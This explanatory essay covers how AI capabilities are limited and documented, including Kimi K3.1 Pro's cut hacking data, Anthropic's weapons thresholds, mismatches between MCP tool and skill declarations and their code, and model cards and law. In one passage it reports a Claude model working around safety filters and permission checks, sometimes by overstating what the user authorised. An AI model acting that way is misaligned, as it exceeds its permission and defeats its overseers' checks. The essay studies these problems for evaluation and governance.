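### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

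In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing what the model learnt. It was about to release the model with open weights, which would let anyone download the trained network. Moonshot announced the measure amid growing fears of AI-assisted hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

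Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and tested the resulting model on real software flaws. Constantin reports that this model, the one released, exploited 81% of them. A version trained with the material exploited 90.5%, and the previous model, K3, exploited 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained.

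This may be partly because writing an exploit uses ordinary programming skills, such as reading code and finding bugs, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later training wouldn't have erased what the base had already learnt about attacks.

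Moonshot published the score, which made the model's remaining hacking ability clear, and didn't claim that the model couldn't hack. Anyone who knew only that the training data left out cyberattacks could have badly underestimated that ability. The 81% is also a minimum, because users with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material. The 90.5% gives a rough idea of what they might recover.

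A US government evaluation of K3 produced a negative result with stated limits. The standards agency NIST reported that K3 scored 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. According to TechInformed, K3 did not run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The evaluators could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how they had to host it, and they gave its overall estimate a wider margin of error.

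With no successes in 41 attempts, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 7% on K3's success rate on similar tasks. This bound applies only with the tools and prompts the evaluators used. It doesn't apply to K3.1 Pro, which more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version explains the company's two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the preceding version had reached only CB-1.

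Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which participants used the model for 16 hours. It had two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

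Other results were less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz expects somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that limit these models, and doubts Anthropic's method would detect the resulting jump in ability in advance.

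The exercise itself gives some reasons for that doubt. The teams had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so their low scores may partly reflect poor elicitation. An expert with good judgement might also make up for the model's main weakness by discarding its bad ideas. And Mahran's argument applies to the graders, who could have given a workable plan a low score if they didn't recognise that it would work. Any of these could have made the model look less capable than it was, though they don't show that it had reached CB-2.

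### Claims limited to a user, a budget and a period

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle support a narrower claim about misuse, because people can misuse only the abilities they manage to bring out. The claim would be that a given kind of user, with a given budget, couldn't get the model to do a given task before a given date. A negative result supports this if the testers' methods were at least as effective as any that such a user could apply. The user then couldn't get a higher score than the testers' best, even if the model could do better with a method that neither has.

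Suppose a company that offers a model only through its website wants to claim that no customer without security training could use it to get a working exploit for a particular router by spending $10,000 over the next three months. The company hires security experts, gives them a version without safeguards, lets them fine-tune it and allows them ten times the budget. If they all fail, the claim is reasonable, though it assumes that no amateur will think of something the experts missed. The same result wouldn't support a claim about a government's hackers, who may have more skill and money than the testers.

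The testers also need to keep their advantage over users, and one way to do this is to let them test a version with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. If skilled testers fail using Mythos, that is therefore better evidence about what ordinary Fable users can do than if they fail using Fable. If somebody stole the weights, they could remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model, and the evidence would lose much of its value.

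The budget matters partly because a user can try many times. By the 3/n rule, if testers have failed n times, a user who makes m attempts could still have up to roughly a 3m/n chance of succeeding at least once, when 3m/n is small. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the testers need 60 failures for every attempt the user can make. For a user with 1,000 attempts, they would need 60,000 failures, unless they have good reason to think their methods work better than the user's.

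An end date is necessary because elicitation improves. When Meta published its low scores for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, Glazunov and Brand had been working on Naptime since mid-2023. A claim about what anybody could do with GPT-4 Turbo would therefore have been doubtful from the start, while a claim about amateurs using ordinary prompts for a few months might well have been correct. A company that hosts its own model can repeat the tests when better methods appear and withdraw the model if it fails. Moonshot can't recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any claim about that model has to allow for methods that people invent years from now.

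Limiting the claim to certain users doesn't help if the concern is what a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an autonomous system with harmful aims might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Testers can compare their skills and budget with an attacker's, but they have no similar way to show that they can draw out a model's abilities better than the model itself can.

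## Do tool and skill declarations match the software behind them?

The tools that a language model calls are mostly ordinary programs, so anyone with the source code can check a tool against its description, although testers can't determine the model's own abilities by inspecting its network. Checking the tools matters because the argument for enforced lists assumes that each permitted operation has only its stated effects.

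In 2026, two research groups compared declarations with the underlying software on a large scale, one for MCP tools and one for agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads and follows. Both found many mismatches. The tool descriptions most often overstated what the tools could do, while the skills' capability lists more often left something out.

### Tool descriptions and their code

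A model choosing an MCP tool sees its name, input format and description but not its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch using four sets. Φ_claim contains the functions that the description claims and Φ_act those that the code performs. Ψ_claim contains the declared side effects and Ψ_act the actual ones. A tool is inconsistent if

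Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The description must list every function the software has and no others. It must also list every side effect that occurs, but it can include some that never occur, because an unnecessary warning does not count as an error.

The researchers illustrate seven kinds of mismatch with a tool that finds files:

| Error | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
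| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Wrong function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous description | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
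| Undeclared change | Search local files by name | First gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data transfer | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. Their detector flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools with descriptions and 9.93% of all tools.

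The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of the cases, but 35% of all the servers had at least one such tool. If a user connected an agent to three servers chosen at random from the full set, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one of them had an inconsistent tool.

Overclaimed functions were the most common error, at 35.4% of cases. Function mismatches of all kinds made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. One tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead. Another, which was supposed only to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.

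An overclaim can be dangerous as well as disappointing. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. An operator who relied on the description would have permitted a tool that could spend money without the user's approval.

### How many mismatches the detector missed

The detector collects a tool's main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide between them.

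The wording of the question made a large difference. In a sample of 400 tools that people also checked by hand, the detector found only 47% of the inconsistent tools with the first question alone. With the second, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. With all three prompts, it found 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

That last figure is probably too high for the full collection. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that the detector had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the cleared ones (2.5%) were inconsistent. But in the full collection the detector cleared 15,123 tools. If 2.5% of those were also inconsistent, it missed about 380 and found roughly 83% of the inconsistent tools, and the true rate of inconsistency is nearer 13% than 11.2%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five errors.

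The study also covers only Python servers, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. The detector reads code without running it, so it can miss behaviour that occurs only under certain conditions.

### Why tool descriptions claim too much

Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions list functions the developers intended to write but never did. Developers also have something to gain from an impressive description. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among servers that all did the same job. The models chose the server with a description that met the researchers' quality standard in 72% of cases, compared with a baseline of 20%.

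The standard included accuracy, so this experiment did not reward false descriptions. But a model that can't see the code would presumably respond in much the same way to a well-written false claim, which creates the incentive behind the market for lemons described earlier. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an input.

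MCP's annotations, the labels for properties such as "read-only" and "destructive", leave less room for salesmanship. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% had no annotations. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Without that publisher, the share with no annotations rises to 47%.

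Only 3.1% of the tools were labeled destructive. Trofimov and Novikov read the labels but not the code, so their census doesn't show how many of the other tools are destructive.

### What agent skills declare

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job. An agent that loads the skill follows the instructions and can run the scripts with whatever access it already has. The author may fill in a field called "allowed-tools" in the header of the main file.

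Despite its name, this field usually doesn't restrict anything. In Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two coding agents, it lists tools the agent may use without asking the user first, according to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026). The agent can still use other tools. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the specification does not define how to enforce the field and that agents differ in whether they act on it. The specification calls the field experimental, as Willison (2025) pointed out in a post about its release.

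In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared this field with the contents of skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. They collected 6,309 skills, of which 6,061 had a readable header. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do, such as run shell commands or send data over the network.

| | skillsmp | ClawHub | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
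| Skills with a readable header | 3,865 | 2,196 | 6,061 |
| Skills that declare any tools | 382 (9.9%) | 388 (17.7%) | 770 (12.7%) |
| Share of those that understate what the skill can do | 31% | 88% | 59% |

Among the 770 skills that declared tools, 39% listed something they did not appear to need. Some of these also left out something they did appear to need, and only 22% of the 770 had a list that matched. Skill authors tended to leave out shell commands and network access and to add unnecessary permission to read files.

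These figures cover only the five kinds of capability that the field has entries for. The field has no entry for reading passwords or other credentials, which 13% of all the skills appeared able to do.

The overall figure of 59% is about midway between the two marketplaces' very different rates because they supplied nearly equal numbers of skills with declarations. A different mix would have changed the figure. Pandey and colleagues also chose skills of middling popularity, leaving out the most popular and the unused, and 266 of the skills came from one publisher. They warn against treating their figures as rates for either marketplace as a whole.

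They also don't report how accurately the model inferred capabilities. In sandbox runs, they saw 91 skills with declarations use a capability of a kind the field can express, and 54 of those used one that their list omitted. But some of that activity may have come from the agent running the test. In a smaller group of tests that included a control, the agent also used the shell in every control run.

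Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which makes the scanner. The company has not released its prompts or the full results, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

Whether an omission is a mistake depends on what the field is for. An author who wants users to approve every shell command should leave the shell out of a list of tools that run without approval. Pandey and colleagues would count that omission as an understatement. It would mislead anyone who read the list as a limit on what the agent can do, but the agent would still ask before running the command. An unnecessary entry does more direct harm, because it removes an approval prompt that might have stopped a bad action.

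### The opposite error on Android

Older studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found that developers usually asked for more access than their software needed. The best-known is *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011). Android required each app to list the permissions it needed, such as access to the camera or contacts, and showed users the list before installation. Android blocked any app that tried to read the contacts without the right permission.

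The researchers wrote a program called Stowaway to find permissions that an app requested but did not need. They first had to work out which operations required permissions, and which ones, because Android's documentation covered only 78 such operations. They found 1,259 by logging permission checks during automated tests. Stowaway then searched each app's code for those operations and calculated the largest set of permissions the app might need.

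Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) for requesting permissions they didn't need. The researchers checked another 40 apps by hand and confirmed 17 of the 18 that Stowaway had flagged. Among the apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had just one.

Many of these errors came from confusion. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Other developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove permissions they had used in testing. Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions in advance, because Android would not automatically install an update that requested new ones.

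Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between apps and skills to enforcement. When an Android developer left out a necessary permission, part of the app stopped working, so the developer noticed and added it. An unnecessary permission broke nothing and could stay on the list for years. When a skill's author leaves out a tool, the skill still works and the user at most sees an extra prompt. These prompts are also becoming rarer, because Anthropic now starts Claude Code on several paid plans in a mode meant to eliminate them.

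### Does enforcement explain the difference?

Enforcement explains why working Android apps rarely had missing permissions, but it explains much less about how often authors leave things out when they are free to do so. Neither marketplace checks skills against their lists, yet the rate of understatement was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on the other. ClawHub's skills appeared to do more, so their authors may have had more to leave out.

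The reversal may not hold on skillsmp. On ClawHub, only about 47 of the 388 skills with declarations did not understate their needs. Across both marketplaces, 147 skills overstated their needs but did not understate them, so at least 100 of those must have been on skillsmp. That is 26% of its skills with declarations, close to the 31% that understated. Overstatement could be the more common error there once skills that made both errors are included.

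MCP descriptions also complicate the explanation, because nothing enforces them either, yet their most common error is claiming too much. A tool's developer gains users by claiming an extra function, whereas a skill's author gains little by listing an extra tool. Errors in declarations therefore seem to depend on what the author gains or loses from each entry, as well as on enforcement.

The methods also differ in ways that could exaggerate the contrast. Stowaway checked only for unnecessary permissions, so Felt and colleagues could not have found that omissions were more common. Stowaway's generous estimate of what an app might need would have hidden some unnecessary permissions. In the skills study, a generous estimate of what a skill could do would instead create apparent omissions.

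Android also required every app to list its permissions and offered 134 specific ones. The skills field is optional and so new that many authors may not know what it does. Even without enforcement, how often authors use the field can vary widely. In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library written mostly by one team, 100 of 163 skills include the field, compared with one in eight in the marketplaces.

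To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers could ask a group of authors to write skills for the same set of jobs. A random half would use an agent that blocks every tool missing from the header, and the rest would use an agent that treats the field as it does now. The researchers would then compare each list with its code, using the same method throughout. If Pandey and colleagues are right, the first half should leave out fewer tools and perhaps list more unnecessary ones.

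Researchers could more easily compare the tool lists that the same Claude Code users write for skills and for subagents, which are helpers that take on part of a job. Anthropic documents a subagent's tool list as one way to control which tools Claude can use. However, subagents and skills may do different kinds of work.

Authors would also have to run what they write, because under enforcement they can correct an omission only if somebody sees the failure it causes. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents wrote permission lists. The agents often left out necessary permissions and added unnecessary ones.

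Enforcing today's lists as written would restrict little. In the scientific library, 94 of the 100 skills with declarations listed a shell, the same entry that removed nearly all the email assistant's limits.

### What a registry can verify

People who design registries of agents and tools now treat a listing as a claim that needs evidence. Xu writes in *OpenAgenet* (2026) that a description alone does not establish who controls a resource, whether they are authorised to offer it, or whether it is fit to use. The proposed registry checks these separately.

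*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) calls for evidence that an agent has performed the claimed task under stated conditions. For each successful check, its registry would store a receipt on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The receipt would be evidence that the agent can do the task, but not that it can do nothing else. It would also be only as good as the original test, because the blockchain protects the record from changes but doesn't improve the test.

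A declaration can set an upper limit on what software does only if somebody looks for behaviour that the publisher did not mention. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries compare descriptions with code before publication and reject clear mismatches. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the author, write the list of capabilities. The assessor would sign the list and tie it to the exact version inspected. They have not built this system, and caution that an assessor could still miss something.

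More detailed labels would help assessors record what they find. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five proposals for new MCP annotations, and developers have made four proposals for new fields in the skills format. The new labels and fields would let an honest publisher declare more, but they could be false, just as the existing labels can.

A correct assessment can go out of date even if the files the assessor read don't change, because many skills download other software when they run. Of the 2,871 skills in the marketplace study that declared such dependencies, 2,830 did not specify a fixed version for at least one of them. The developer of that dependency could release a new version that deletes files, and the skill would use that version the next time it downloaded the dependency. An assessor can prevent this by requiring fixed versions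 and inspecting those too.

That remedy works only for software that the user installs. Many MCP tools run on the publisher's server, where the publisher can replace the code at any time. The registry can test the tool from outside, but it can't confirm that the server runs the code the registry inspected unless the publisher provides another way to check.

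## What model documentation lists and what it leaves out

Nobody can check a language model's abilities by reading its code, so people who buy, modify or regulate models depend heavily on what developers write about them. Developers publish most of this information in model cards and system cards, which grew out of a proposal for documenting much simpler models.

### Cards for models with one task

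*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. At the time, people often learned of a model's faults when those faults harmed them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face, and later research showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

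Under "intended use", the developer lists the uses and users it had in mind, as well as uses that are out of scope. The researchers took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The card also breaks test results down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting or camera type, because an average can hide a failure that affects only some groups or conditions.

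The sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a program that decides whether a face is smiling. Its intended uses include finding cheerful photographs in a collection and describing pictures to blind people. Judging emotions is out of scope, because the people who labelled the training pictures recorded only what each face looked like. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's.

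Such a card is useful because the program has one task, so the developer can work out which conditions might affect its answer and test each of them. But the warning about emotions doesn't restrict even this program. If an employer uses it to pick cheerful job applicants, the program will still label smiles, and the employer will misread the labels.

### Intended use without a single task

A general-purpose model can do things outside its documented uses. If a developer documents a model for programming and a user asks it to draft a will, it will probably draft one. The uses listed under "intended use" are therefore only some of what the model can do, and under "out-of-scope use" the developer is asking users not to use the model in certain ways.

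Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, still has a heading for intended usage, where Google calls the model "particularly well-suited" to applications that need agentic performance, advanced coding, algorithmic development, or an understanding of long or mixed-media inputs. The list doesn't include poetry, but readers wouldn't conclude from this that the model can't write it.

Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for limitations and acceptable uses. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, lists the earlier card as last updated on November 18, 2025, three months before the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The earlier card therefore can't include a weakness that first appeared in the newer model. Similarly, the July card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings, refers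 readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for limitations (Google DeepMind, 2026).

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It has chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents, alignment, model welfare and capabilities, but no heading for intended use. A short passage refers readers to a separate usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets conditions for risky ones. The capabilities chapter is mostly test results, on subjects from programming to organic chemistry.

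The card contains one clear limit on what the model can do: "Claude outputs text only." This follows from how Anthropic built the model, so it is probably as reliable as such a limit can be. But it rules out very little, because text can be code for a computer virus or a command to a tool.

Anthropic also reports behaviour that nobody would list as an intended use. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million.

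In an unusually direct statement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown flaws and devise new attacks on a wide range of well-defended computers "without a person guiding each step". This statement describes the minimum the model can do, and OpenAI gives it as the reason for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI revised the card several times in the month it appeared. Six days after publication, it expanded its account of the alignment tests to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. On September 29 it added an appendix on "dots", a new product that runs on Astra. OpenAI describes dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything", which doesn't rule out any use.

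### What most cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models, from October 2022 or earlier on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 43% of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers searched each card for keywords to see which sections its author had filled in. The table gives the percentage of cards with each section filled in, for all cards and for the 100 most-downloaded models.

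| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. Of the cards with a section on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, such as generating tweets about Indian politics, and only 8.1% discussed misuse or out-of-scope uses. Some developers put such warnings under limitations instead, so the share of cards with a warning somewhere was probably higher.

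*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) found more attention to excluded uses, though in a much smaller sample. Roughly 60% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined included something about out-of-scope use. The two studies chose their cards and identified topics differently, so the figures don't establish that practice improved. The 100 cards had 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so a program or a hurried reader looking for "out-of-scope use" could easily miss it under another name.

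Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. Three language models voted on whether public documents covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Covering out-of-scope use was worth up to three points, and covering deception up to four. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of the 200 points available for deception. The score measures how much a developer has written, so a detailed but false account could earn full marks.

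### Cards for people who modify a model

An open-weight model's card becomes less informative when other developers train the model further, because they may add abilities or weaken its refusals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's cards serve these developers badly.

Researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the 500 had some safety information, though this was detected by keyword and could be very brief. Many safety sections included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't explain what the developer had tested or what made the safeguards fail. Among these 500 models, the more popular ones did not have fuller documentation.

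One important omission is a model's ancestry. Developers often train a model on text or ratings produced by another one, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits. Suppose a company wants to build a medical assistant from a downloaded model that refuses dangerous requests. If the model card omits that the model learned to refuse by imitating another developer's chatbot, the company can't look up that chatbot's known weaknesses or judge how well the refusals will survive further training.

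Chae and colleagues also point out that publishing a card doesn't force anyone to follow it. Developers can publish an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden or restricted uses, but only 21.2% of the 500 models had one in their documentation. 61.4% of the models came with permissive open-source licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, gives users such broad rights that a separate policy against certain uses may have no legal force. If it has none, users are legally free to ignore an "out of scope" label.

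Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that records a model's ancestry and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. They would combine it with a standard use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. They acknowledge that even then, a developer often couldn't find out what people were doing with downloaded copies, and suggest that hosting sites remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. That could slow the spread of a model but wouldn't affect copies people already have.

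### Thirty deployed agents

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so a card for the underlying model describes only part of that behaviour. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects public information on 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Staufer, Feng and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields.

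The gaps were concentrated in safety. Each agent had eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one. Only four agents had a system card of their own, and the developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

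In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" if they had confirmed that an agent lacked something and "None found" if they had found no public information about it. This follows the open-world assumption, because missing information is not treated as evidence of a missing safeguard. For example, an entry for a Google agent describes training that helps the model recognise high-stakes actions, but has "None found" for sandboxing. Google may isolate the agent without saying so publicly.

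The researchers sent their entries to the companies and gave them four weeks to make corrections, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. Some safeguards may therefore exist even though their fields are empty.

### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for high-risk systems start from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

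Annex IV of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document this purpose, the system's accuracy for the groups of people concerned, and the harm it could foreseeably cause. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed, but it is legally binding. The provider must also plan for misuse that it can reasonably foresee, so leaving an obvious danger off a list doesn't remove the provider's responsibility for it.

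The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Annex XI still requires developers to list the tasks they intend a model to perform and the kinds of systems that could include it, and to document its design, its training and any acceptable use policy. The Act does not make the task list a limit on what the model can do. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, developers must also test for and reduce serious dangers, whether or not these relate to a listed task.

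A voluntary code of practice, which several major developers have signed, provides a standard documentation form. According to Chae and colleagues, the form covers training data, copyright, capabilities and limitations, and intended uses and restrictions. They also note that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence generally don't have to give companies building on it the documentation the Act otherwise requires, unless the model poses systemic risk. People who modify open models may therefore get the least information, although they have the most freedom to change what the model does.

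The intended purpose also determines who has to comply. If a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the legal duties that follow. The chatbot's original developer would normally have to help by supplying information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot could rank applicants just as well after such a statement.

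US law ties permission to sell a medical device to its intended use, which regulators infer from labels, advertisements and the maker's other statements. The maker may have to apply again to sell the device for a new use. These rules limit what the maker may sell the device for, but doctors can generally still use it for other purposes.

Developers update software often, and filing a full application for each significant change would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a list of planned changes with its application, called a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks the maker to describe each change, explain how it will test it and assess the risks. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems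 that keep learning after they go on sale.

Suppose a company sells a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program for two more makes of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company could then release an update that passes, but it could not use the plan to start selling the program as a tumour detector.

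Like the airline timetable described earlier, a list of permitted changes can be complete because the maker decides which updates to release. The list doesn't cover everything the updated program might do, so the plan also needs tests. Those tests are manageable when a program has one intended use, but a developer updating a general-purpose model would have to choose which of its many uses to retest.

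### The case for documenting anyway

Even if documentation doesn't limit what a model does, its defenders can argue that it helps people decide who should fix a problem. *Building Trust* (2024) recommends that a model's card state which known issues the producer can't or won't fix. In one example, the producer declares that its language model has no protections and that prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the model's input) are out of scope. A company that puts the model in an email assistant then knows it has to supply its own protection.

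Testers can also use a record of intended uses to decide where to start. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing a model on data typical of its intended use and on harder cases. For example, a company that wants a face-recognition model for its office should test it on people like its staff and on others who might visit, such as children and elderly people.

Breaking down test results can reveal faults before users find them. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Some users discovered that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version did much better. If the developers had tested each word separately and published the results with the first version, they might have fixed the problem earlier.

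Developers may also gain from writing model cards. Liang and colleagues spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. This gives developers a reason to publish a card, but not necessarily to include unfavorable information about the model.

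Critics object that documentation can be an easy way to pass responsibility for harm to someone less able to prevent it. In Liang and colleagues' study, 89.2% of the limitations sections for the top 100 models contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents often leave safeguards to their customers. HubSpot's customers, for example, can't inspect the model underlying its agents, and HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use the agents.

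Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it, so they also recommended outside audits. An auditor or journalist can at least ask about what is missing. When Google published a late and brief card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the AI governance specialist Kevin Bankston noticed that it lacked important safety results. According to Fortune, he suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished and decided to withhold the results until the model's full release.

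Readers could tell these explanations apart if developers had to fill in a standard form and choose between "not tested", "tested but not published" and a result. Developers could still lie, but it is easier to hold them accountable for a false entry than for an omitted heading.
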